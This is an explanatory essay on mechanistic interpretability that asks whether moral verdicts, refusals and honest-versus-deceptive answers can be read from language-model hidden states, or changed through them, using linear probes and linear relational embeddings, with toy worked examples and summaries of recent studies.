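# Whether moral and evaluative judgments have linear relational structure in language models

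## What it means for a judgment to be a linear relation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these vectors how a model arrives at its answers. For some facts, such as which instrument a musician plays, the route is simple. The same linear operation takes a model's vector for "Miles Davis" to something close to its vector for "trumpet", and its vector for "Carol Jantsch" to something close to its vector for "tuba".

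Models also make value judgments. They complete sentences about theft with "wrong", refuse to help build a bomb, and can answer the same question honestly or deceptively. If these judgments had the same simple structure as facts, an engineer could read a judgment from a model's internals with a single vector, and perhaps change it with one too. But "the same structure" can mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others.

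### Hidden states and directions

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model holds one vector per token. That vector is the token's hidden state (researchers also call it the residual stream). In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, it is a list of 4,096 numbers. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on the token's own vector:

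new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The model takes its prediction of the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

A direction is a vector in this same space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, so that how far a hidden state extends along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two versions. The strong version holds that every concept works this way and that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak version holds that only some concepts work this way. The survey describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cites a fair number of counterexamples. So there is no general guarantee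 that right and wrong have a direction, and researchers have to test for one.

### Finding a direction and scoring it

Researchers mostly find directions in one of two ways, both using labelled examples. The simpler is the difference of means, which is the difference between the average hidden state of the acceptable acts and that of the wrong acts. The other is to train a linear probe and use its list of weights as the direction. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

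A toy case in which hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands shows how these differ. Two acceptable acts sit at (5, 1) and (1, 1), and two wrong acts at (4, −1) and (−2, −1). The class means are (3, 1) and (1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). A state's score along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Along (2, 2), the acceptable acts score 12 and 4, and the wrong acts score 6 and −6.

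The usual measure of how well the scores separate acceptable acts from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all acceptable–wrong pairs in which the acceptable act gets the higher score. Here there are four such pairs, and one is in the wrong order because the acceptable act scores 4 and the wrong act scores 6, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong acts tend to score higher than acceptable ones.

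Another direction, (0, 1), ignores the first number. The acceptable acts both score 1 and the wrong acts both score −1, so the AUROC is 1. A well-fitted probe would lean toward this direction, because it discounts directions along which members of the same class spread widely, as they do here in the first number. The two directions can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is the same multiply-and-add divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 2 / (2.83 × 1), or about 0.71, so the two recipes give directions 45 degrees apart for the same four acts.

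The gap also appears in actual models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Directions that accounted for the spread within each class reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means.

Cosines are harder to interpret than AUROCs because no fixed value counts as high. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.26 among probe directions for six kinds of moral concern in a small model, OLMo-2 1B. For six matched non-moral concepts, on which the probes worked well, the average was 0.013. Compared with that baseline, 0.26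 is substantial overlap, though far from a single shared direction.

### Readable is not the same as used

Finding a direction that separates right from wrong shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model does anything with it. To find out, researchers intervene on the hidden state and watch the output. One intervention is steering, which adds the direction v at some strength α:

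h′ = h + αv

If the model's answers shift toward "acceptable" when v goes in, the direction has some causal influence on them. The opposite intervention is removal, which subtracts whatever part of the hidden state lies along a direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model gets worse at moral questions afterwards, it was relying on something along w. If nothing changes, that doesn't show that w was unused, since the model may encode the same information elsewhere. The toy case has this problem. Removing (0, 1) leaves the four states at (5, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 0), and the first number alone still ranks three of the four pairs correctly.

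A direction that predicts an attribute well from a model's hidden states can still be useless for changing the model's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. To test each probe's direction, they copied one person's component along it into the hidden state of someone born in a different decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but its direction hardly moved the prediction, and the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less closely but cut the error to 7.1, not far from the 6.4 of a direction chosen purely for its effect on the output.

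The reason is a matter of division. Along each independent axis of variation in the data, a least-squares probe sets its weight to

weight = covariance with the target / variance along the axis

Along axes where hidden states barely vary, the denominator is tiny, so even a small accidental correlation with birth year produces an enormous weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. The same problem can affect a probe for wrongness, which may fit its data very well yet point mostly along axes the model does not use.

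Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for truth probes in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took the direction of a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it into features, the recurring components that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from hidden states. Of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Part of what the probe picked up therefore did drive the answers, but the probe's weights alone could not show which part.

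A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found middle-layer states that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. It also found that the final-layer states for the objects were easy to read but had no influence on the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a judgment is absent, and a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses it.

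Even among directions that do steer a model, the one that best detects a property is usually not the one that best changes it. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe was a better detector than the difference of means but moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much, with both held to the same amount of disturbance on unrelated text.

### From properties to relations

Everything so far concerns a property. One vector takes in a case and gives back one number: how wrong, how true, how harmful. A relation is a richer thing. It pairs subjects with objects, as "capital of" pairs France with Paris and Italy with Rome, and the object changes with the subject. No single score can do that job. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, write a linear relation as a map

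R(s) = Ws + b

where s is the subject's hidden state, W is a matrix and b is an offset, together known as a linear relational embedding. If W does nothing, the map reduces to s + b, which moves every subject by the same vector. That is a single direction doing duty as a relation, and it is the simplest case a linear account allows.

Three normative relations are candidates for this treatment, and they turn out to differ in kind.

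The first relation maps an act to a verdict. The subject is a description of conduct and the object is a word such as "justified" or "wrong". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and look at which word the model prefers next. This mapping assigns a property to the act, although it has the form of a relation. With only two verdicts, the matrix W needs only to compute one score from the act and push the output toward one word or the other. A map with so few possible answers will also agree with the model fairly often by chance, so agreement is weaker evidence here than it is for capitals.

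The second relation takes a harmful request to a refusal, so its object is something the model does. The relation involves two steps: the model has to register that the request is harmful, and it has to decline. A model can do one without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing its judgment of harm. A linear account of this relation therefore has to link the two steps, by claiming that the push toward refusal rises linearly with the harm the model has registered, for requests of every sort. Finding a clean direction for each step does not establish that claim.

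The third takes a deceptive answer to its honest counterpart. The subject and object are two versions of one answer, and the object depends on the subject, since a lie about the earth's shape and a lie about vaccines have different honest counterparts. In this respect it is the closest of the three to a factual relation. The natural linear hypothesis is a simple shift, in which adding the same vector b to any deceptive answer gives the honest answer on the same subject. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out why such a vector is hard to find. One can subtract "male" from "female" because each is a single word, but no single word in "The earth is flat" is the false one. They instead run the model on many pairs of contrasting prompts, take the difference between the two hidden states in each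 pair, scale the differences to equal length and add them up. This always yields some vector, so one still has to check whether the individual differences point in a similar direction to it.

### Three tests

Three tests provide most of the evidence that a judgment has linear structure in a meaningful sense. Each has one version that reads the model with probes and another that intervenes on it with steering or removal. Passing the probe version alone shows only that the judgment can be read from the model.

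To test whether a direction is consistent, researchers fit it on one set of cases, then apply it unchanged to other datasets, wordings and contexts. The direction passes if its AUROC stays high, or if adding it keeps shifting answers the same way. It fails if its AUROC falls to near 0.5. It also fails if its AUROC falls well below 0.5, which means the direction still tracks the distinction but with the sign flipped. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted an "ethics" direction on yes-or-no answers to ethical questions, then put a short exchange declaring "opposite day" before the questions. The order of the answers along the direction reversed. Comparing the cosines of directions fitted separately on two datasets is a weaker test, since a low cosine may reflect the fitting method more than the model.

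The test of content independence varies the subject matter. For example, a direction fitted on thefts and assaults is tried on broken promises. If it works only on the topics it was fitted on, it fails, and it probably reflects an association between words like "stab" and "wrong". The most useful test items are minimal pairs, two phrases that differ in a word or so and call for opposite verdicts, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. A direction that follows the topic cannot tell these apart. As Liga and colleagues note, a moral prompt has moral content, calls for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally", and a component inside the model could be responding to any of these. A direction for "bad in any way at all" would pass every change of moral topic without being specific to morality, so the test needs bad manners and imprudent shortcuts among its controls.

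Several studies draw their cases from ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They left out dilemmas and discarded scenarios on which their English-speaking annotators disagreed, so ETHICS tests a direction only on easy cases.

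Compositionality, the most demanding of the three, requires that the representation of a combined case follow from the representations of its parts. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) measures this by building the best approximation it can from explicitly combined parts and checking how close it comes to the real vector. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) does this for compound words, predicting the vector for "bookstore" from those for "book" and "store". Simple addition gave an average cosine of 0.77 with the true vector across three modern embedding models (models that turn text into vectors), and a fitted linear map gave 0.87. These scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Addition scored 0.89 in BERT, an older model, but BERT's vectors for unrelated compounds were already so alike that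 the prediction stood out from chance far less.

Language has well-known cases where adding up the meanings of the words gives the wrong meaning for the phrase. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) mentions "hot dog" and "yeah right", the second of which means the opposite of what it says. Ordinary moral judgments have similar cases. Adding "without telling her" to "selling her car" makes the act worse, but adding it to "planning her birthday party" makes the act, if anything, nicer. A purely additive representation has to shift the judgment of both acts in the same direction.

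## How linear maps recover facts from a language model

Representing relations as matrices predates today's language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix gives roughly the vector of the related concept. Their first example was arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting past 9 returns to 0. If the digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, "plus 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7. Their program was trained on 70 of the 90 facts of this kind and learned its own arrangement, which also got the other 20 right.

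Language models are not designed to be linear, and many layers of non-linear computation lie between the name "Miles Davis" and the word "trumpet". Surprisingly, Hernandez and colleagues found that for a good number of relations, one matrix and one offset can approximate what most of those layers compute.

### Deriving the map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis", after one of the earlier or middle layers. Let o be the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which determines the model's next word. The first layers have already enriched s with facts about Davis, such as the trumpet and the town of his birth. Everything the model does between s and o is some function F:

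o = F(s, c)

Here c is the rest of the prompt, which makes this a question about instruments and not about birthplaces.

F is not linear, but a smooth function looks nearly linear close up. Around a particular subject s₀, the standard first-order approximation is

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes as one number in s changes. In GPT-J, the open model with 6 billion parameters on which Hernandez and colleagues ran most of their tests, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying out the brackets gives the familiar form:

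F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W comes directly from the model's computation, unlike a probe's weights, so it contains only what the later layers respond to, at least for states near s₀.

An approximation centred on Miles Davis may be poor for Carol Jantsch, so Hernandez and colleagues compute W and b at eight subjects and average the results. Each of the eight prompts first lists the other seven facts, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument. The scores levelled off after about five examples, and eight was the most that fitted on their graphics card.

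The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow. For the sports that athletes play, moving from one subject to another changed the output about 2.5 times as much as W predicted. For countries and their capitals the figure was 4.2. One likely reason is that the model repeatedly rescales its hidden states, so the slopes give the direction of a change better than its size. The remedy is to multiply W by a constant β, which gives the final form of the linear relational embedding, or LRE:

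LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, they set β to 2.25 for every relation. The derivation doesn't determine this value; they chose it because it made their two tests of the map agree best. Averaged over relations, the map matches the model's answer 43% of the time with β at 1 and 59% of the time with β at 2.25.

### A toy model with two numbers

A toy model shows what each part of the formula does. Its hidden states have two numbers, and at the end it answers "trumpet" if the first number is larger and "guitar" if the second is. Its later layers do three things to a musician's state:

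1. They swap the two numbers.
2. They move each number 2 further from zero. (They triple numbers between −1 and 1 instead, so that there is no jump at zero.)
3. They add 5 to the first number, because the prompt makes "trumpet" the likelier word.

The vector for a trumpeter, (−2, 2), becomes (2, −2), then (4, −4), then (9, −4), so the model outputs "trumpet". The vector for a guitarist, (2, −2), becomes (−2, 2), then (−4, 4), then (1, 4), so the model outputs "guitar".

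Fitting an LRE on these two musicians starts with the slopes. Near either musician, a small change in the first input number produces an equal change in the second output number, and a small change in the second input number produces an equal change in the first output number, so W is the matrix that swaps two numbers. The offset F(s₀) − Ws₀ is (9, −4) − (2, −2) = (7, −2) for the trumpeter and (1, 4) − (−2, 2) = (3, 2) for the guitarist, and the average is b = (5, 0).

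For a new musician at (3, −1), the model computes (−1, 3), then (−3, 5), then (2, 5), and answers "guitar". With β = 1, the map gives (−1, 3) + (5, 0) = (4, 3), which is "trumpet", because the offset includes the prompt's bias toward trumpets and the slopes are too small to outweigh it. With β = 2, the map gives (−2, 6) + (5, 0) = (3, 6), which is "guitar". This matches the model's answer, though not its exact output.

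### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues test each map in two ways. One is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top answer matches the model's. In the toy model, the top answers for the new musician match when β = 2 but not when β = 1.

Causality tests whether the map can also say how to change the model's answer. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer "guitar" for a trumpeter. Take the output state o for the trumpeter and the output state o′ for some guitarist, and run the map backwards to find the change in s that should turn one into the other:

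Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o) / β

The edit then adds Δs to the subject's hidden state, and the model's remaining layers compute the answer from there. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top answer. In the toy model, o′ − o is (1, 4) − (9, −4) = (−8, 8). Swapping the numbers back and halving them gives Δs = (4, −4), which moves the trumpeter from (−2, 2) to (2, −2), where the guitarist was. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues leave out the division by β because larger edits worked better.

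In practice, inverting W involves dividing by very small numbers, as with least-squares probes, which produces huge, meaningless changes along directions to which W hardly responds. Inverting only the part of W with the strongest responses avoids this problem. This means keeping between 17 and 243 directions, depending on the relation.

The edits leave the model fluent. After an edit toward "guitar", GPT-J continued the sentence about Miles Davis with "guitar live with his band". To get an upper bound, Hernandez and colleagues replaced the subject's whole hidden state with the other subject's. On the relations they plotted, the edits computed from W worked about as well as this replacement.

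### What the maps got right and wrong

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Of the relations, 26 are factual, 8 concern common sense, 6 are linguistic (such as a verb and its past tense), and 7 are stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested each map only on facts that the model itself got right, which for GPT-J was a little under half of the factual ones. For 48% of the relations they found a map that matched the model on most subjects. These are some of the scores for GPT-J:

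| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative form | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Occupation to gender | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Word to sentiment | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Musician to instrument | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Star to constellation | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark to country | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
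| Company to chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness varies enormously between relations, and the musician example usually used to illustrate the method falls in the middle of the range. Whether a relation has a good linear map does not seem to depend much on how the question is worded. Four ways of asking for a capital gave faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87, and three ways of asking for an occupation gave 0.41 to 0.46. The layer mattered more. For athletes and their sports, maps fitted at any layer from 7 to 17 worked well, but faithfulness dropped sharply after that. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers discard information about the subject to make room for information about the next word.

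Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. This makes sense because the causality test only requires the map to push s in roughly the right direction, after which the model's own non-linear layers produce the answer. For faithfulness, the map has to replace those layers. An edit can therefore succeed even if a linear map poorly describes how the model reaches its answer, and the same applies when steering changes a moral verdict.

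Linear maps fail most clearly on company chief executives. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of its answers at any layer they used. They suggest that when the answers are names of people or companies, there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly. The pattern persists in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for OLMo-3-7B of 0.88 for capitals, 0.07 for fathers and 0.05 for chief executives.

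Information can be linear even when an LRE scores low, because an LRE is only one way to find a linear map. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences to reproduce the probabilities that a model gives its answers. On the tense of a sentence, in the small model Gemma-2-2B, the probe's agreement with the model's answers was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an LRE reached only 0.48. On whether a statement is true, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.90 and 0.92. They needed different prompts, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Still, a failed LRE shows that the average of a few local slopes is a bad approximation, and a linear map may exist anyway.

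Theory also gives a reason to expect linear maps to work. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a subject's hidden state should contain the answer to each relation as a separate component that a linear map can extract. Linear maps trained on real models supported this, going directly from a subject's hidden state to the vector the model uses to score the answer word. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, so does every other model that gives the same next-word probabilities.

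Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of each answer, so a map that produces "University" is marked correct for any university whose name begins with that word. The first token uniquely identifies only 37 of the 69 universities in the dataset. This error matters less for verdicts than for facts, and should rarely arise, because a verdict such as "wrong" or "good" is usually a single token.

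The maps can also recover a fact from the model's hidden state when the model states a falsehood. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence a third time. The model's top answer was true for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here "England", the map's top answer was true 54% of the time. When the prompt instead stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the model's top answer was true 3% of the time and the map's 63%.

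### Why adding one vector is not enough

Hernandez and colleagues also tried a simple shift, s + b, where b is the average of o − s over the examples. Its predictions matched the model's less often than the full LRE's did in all four categories of relation.

The toy model shows why. Its later layers swap the two numbers in a state, which adding the same vector to every state cannot do. For the trumpeter o − s is (11, −6), for the guitarist it is (−1, 6), and the average is (5, 0). Adding this average to the guitarist's state gives (7, −2), which is "trumpet". Adding it to the new musician's state, (3, −1), gives (8, −1), which is also "trumpet".

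More generally, a shift preserves every difference between subjects. If s₁ and s₂ are two trumpeters, then

(s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂

so everything that distinguishes them, such as nationality, century and fame, is still there in the output. To arrive at "trumpet" for both, the model has to discard all of that. A matrix can do so by multiplying the irrelevant directions by something close to zero, and it can also amplify and rotate the ones that matter.

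The matrix adds many more numbers to estimate, and eight examples would normally be far too few. Ordinary linear regression on the same eight pairs of s and o did worse than the LRE, because regression uses only one output per example, whereas the Jacobian gives slopes in every direction around each example.

Adding a single vector does poorly at recovering ordinary facts, which gives some reason to doubt that one vector can turn any deceptive answer into its honest counterpart. But the vector for facts had to go from an early or middle layer to the final one, where hidden states may have a different format. A vector that turns lies into truths can stay within one layer, and it is meant to change only the answer's honesty. Adding the same vector to every hidden state suits that aim because it preserves the differences between them.

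### A relation close to a value judgment

None of the 47 relations is moral, but one is close to evaluative. The word-sentiment relation, which Hernandez and colleagues file under common sense, pairs each of 60 words with one of three sentiments. GPT-J gave the right sentiment for about 47 of the words. The linear map for this relation had a faithfulness of 0.63 and a causality of 0.93.

The causality score is encouraging. In 93% of cases, editing a word's hidden state made the model answer with another word's sentiment. The faithfulness score is less impressive than it looks, because guessing evenly among three answers would give 0.33. It also varied a lot with the choice of the eight words used to fit the map. Over 24 random choices, the standard deviation was 0.16, one of the largest for any relation, compared with 0.07 for capitals.

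Moral verdicts are likely to be harder to recover. A word such as "cruel" has a sentiment of its own, which the model can attach to it in the early layers. The verdict on an act such as "stealing medicine for a dying child" depends on how the words combine, but an LRE uses only the model's state at the subject's last token, here "child". The map can work only if the model has already gathered the whole act into that state, and scores for single words do not show whether it has.

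### Maps of relations or maps of properties

So far, each map has faced only subjects of its own relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied every map to the subjects of every other relation. For example, they fed university degrees into the map that takes an occupation to a gender. If each map captured its own relation and nothing else, it should fail on all the others. (They score a map against the correct answer, where Hernandez and colleagues score it against the model's answer.)

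On the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation's subjects. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations, many with deliberate overlaps. The maps for the gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a personal characteristic were interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on its own subjects and on those of the other two. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Maps from cities to countries and from names to birthplaces also overlapped, since both give a country. The same groups of overlapping relations appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps work mainly by extracting a property, such as country or gender, regardless of the kind of subject it belongs to.

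Some of the overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map that gives a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "greatest" begins with the same token as "great". Christ and colleagues expected all their gender relations to form one block, but these split into two, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, athletes and other people. They also expected the age relations to group together, but these did not overlap.

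They also found that the maps are highly redundant. The 47 matrices hold about 788 million numbers, but a compressed structure of fewer than a million, shared by all the relations and trained on the facts themselves, gave more accurate maps than low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation. Outside arithmetic, the structure could produce a map for an unseen relation only when the map for a similar, familiar relation also worked for it. After training on some relations of the form "plus 6" or "minus 13", it produced maps for unseen ones that were right 96% of the time on average. These arithmetic relations form a regular series, like the rotations of Paccanaro and Hinton but unlike most relations between things in the world.

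The maps do depend on the relation to some extent. The capital map and the currency map extract different things from "France". But the maps fail to separate relations that have the same kind of answer. The models were also fairly small, and whether the result extends to much larger or instruction-tuned models is an open question.

The evidence from Christ and colleagues suggests that much of what makes a relation such as "capital of" seem richer than a property such as wrongness is already in the subject's hidden state, and the linear map only has to extract it. This is the same kind of task as reading a verdict from the description of an act, if "property" is understood broadly enough to include a country, which is one of many values rather than a point on a scale. In this respect the standard for moral judgments is lower than it first appeared, because they can meet the standard set by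 factual relations without having a map specific to morality.

If a gender map fitted on occupations also works on university degrees, a map fitted on moral verdicts may likewise extract badness in general. It therefore needs the same non-moral controls as a single direction. And because gender split into two blocks, researchers cannot assume that one map covers everything people call "wrong".

### How often the model has seen the fact

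How often facts appear in the training text seems to explain much of why capitals have good linear maps and constellations have poor ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used the OLMo models, whose training data are public. They counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same stretch of text across about 2 trillion tokens. They then fitted LREs at eight points during training, using factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues.

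The average number of subject-object co-occurrences for a relation correlated with the causality of its map at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared on its own, so seeing the two together seems to matter most. The maps were nearly perfect, with a mean causality above 0.9, once the average count passed roughly 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It did not matter whether a relation reached this threshold early or late in training.

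A model can recall facts accurately without having a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the map from stars to constellations had a causality of 0.44. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only 21 times on average. A model can also have a good map for a time while its accuracy is still low. At one point in training, the map from foods to their countries had a causality of 0.65, when the model's accuracy was 42%.

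Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, because showing that would require retraining models on altered data. The strength of the link also depends on the measure. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, clearly lower than Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, but they used a different test and counted co-occurrences differently.

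If frequency matters for judgments as it does for facts, a rare moral case may fail a linear test simply because it is rare. Comparing verdicts on unusual acts with the capitals of well-known countries would then be unfair. Matching them for frequency would be fairer, but it is hard to say what to count. Merullo and colleagues had this problem with eight commonsense relations, for which the correlation fell to 0.42. One of these relations pairs a task with the person who does it, and the number of times "researching history" appears near "historian" is a poor measure of how often a model has read about what historians do. Similarly, a full description of an act may never have appeared near the word "wrong", even if the model has read thousands of stories in which people condemn such acts in other words.

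## How the number of possible answers changes the test

Besides frequency, the number of possible answers makes capitals a poor comparison for moral verdicts. There are about 200 capitals, while a verdict on an act is often one of just two words, and a linear map can succeed at a two-word task for much less interesting reasons.

The relevant property of a relation is its cardinality, meaning how many subjects share an object and how many objects a subject has. Here is a factual and a moral example of each main type:

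| Type | Factual example | Moral example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | France → Paris | the lie "The bridge is safe" → the honest answer "The bridge is not safe" |
| Many-to-one | Miles Davis, Louis Armstrong → trumpet | theft, bribery → "bad" |
| Many-to-many | India → Hindi, English; Jamaica → English | cheating a friend at cards → dishonest, disloyal; cheating a stranger at cards → dishonest |

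Relations can also be one-to-many, as when one singer has many songs. Verdicts are an extreme many-to-one relation, with an unlimited number of acts as subjects and only two objects.

### Two answers need only one direction

A language model picks its next word by scoring every word in its vocabulary. Each word has a fixed vector u, and the word's score is uᵀo, the usual multiply-and-add of u with the final hidden state o. An LRE replaces o with βWs + b, so for an act with hidden state s the two scores are

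score of "good" = u_goodᵀ(βWs + b)

score of "bad" = u_badᵀ(βWs + b)

Only the difference between them matters for the verdict:

(u_good − u_bad)ᵀ(βWs + b) = wᵀs + c

Here w = βWᵀ(u_good − u_bad), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and c = (u_good − u_bad)ᵀb. The right-hand side is a linear probe, with one direction w and one constant c. (Llama and similar models also rescale the final state before they score the words, but this divides both scores by the same positive number and can't change which is higher.)

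The same is true in the toy model of musicians. Its LRE with β = 2 swaps the two numbers in a state, doubles them and adds 5 to the first, so a musician at (x, y) gets a score of 2y + 5 for "trumpet" and 2x for "guitar". The trumpet score minus the guitar score is −2x + 2y + 5, so w is (−2, 2) and c is 5. For the new musician at (3, −1), this difference is −3, so the answer is "guitar", as before.

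The argument also works in reverse. Suppose some direction w and constant c separate the hidden states of good acts from those of bad ones. Then this matrix, with an offset built the same way from c, gives the right verdict on every act:

W = (u_good − u_bad)wᵀ / ‖u_good − u_bad‖²

So when there are only two possible answers, saying that the relation is linear is the same as saying that a direction separates the two classes. The faithfulness measure used by Hernandez and colleagues is slightly stricter. It takes the map's top word from the whole vocabulary, so "good" or "bad" must also outscore unrelated words such as "the" and "banana". The map's offset can provide most of the increase needed to put both words above the rest, since it adds the same amount to their scores for every act.

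This is a much weaker result than recovering capitals. With 200 capitals, the map could confuse 19,900 pairs of answers. Each pair has its own direction, and one matrix has to produce all of these directions.

Separating two classes is also easy in a large space. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any set of 4,097 points into two groups, whatever their labels. A probe fitted on 1,000 acts could therefore separate them perfectly even if the verdicts were random. A separating direction is informative only if it also works on acts not used to fit it.

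### Predicting a map's success without the relation

If a map from countries to capitals works well, the reason could lie in the relation "capital of" or in what the hidden state for "France" already contains. Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict how faithful a map would be from the subject's state alone. Their method, the entity lens, works like this:

1. Take some reference subjects of the same kind, such as other countries, and put each into the prompt "… is known for".
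2. Compute the slopes from the subject's hidden state to the output, as for an LRE.
3. Apply the slopes to the differences between the new subject's state and the reference states, average the results, and turn the average into a ranked list of words. For Russia, compared with Spain and Italy, typical words would be "vodka" and "Kremlin".
4. Note how high the list places the model's own answer to the actual question, such as "Moscow" for the capital.

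Only the last of these steps depends on the relation, and it only looks up an answer. Still, across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the typical rank of the answer had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's LRE. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation tends to have a good linear map when its answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. A check that didn't use the lens supported this conclusion. When they had the model write freely about a subject, the right country came up for 96% of cities, but the right father came up for only 11% of people.

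The prediction was wrong for relations with very few or very many possible answers. For the gender of a name, faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than the lens predicted. No name is famous for its gender, but there are only two possible answers. For a person's father, faithfulness was 38 points lower than predicted. The dataset has hundreds of fathers, and hardly any has more than one child in it. Faithfulness was also lower than predicted for mothers and chief executives.

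Even for gender, an easy relation, raw faithfulness was only 0.53 on fewer than ten names, about what random guessing between two genders would give. Cardinality, measured as the average number of subjects per object, was also a weak predictor of faithfulness on its own, with a correlation of 0.36. It seems to matter mostly at the extremes, which include moral verdicts.

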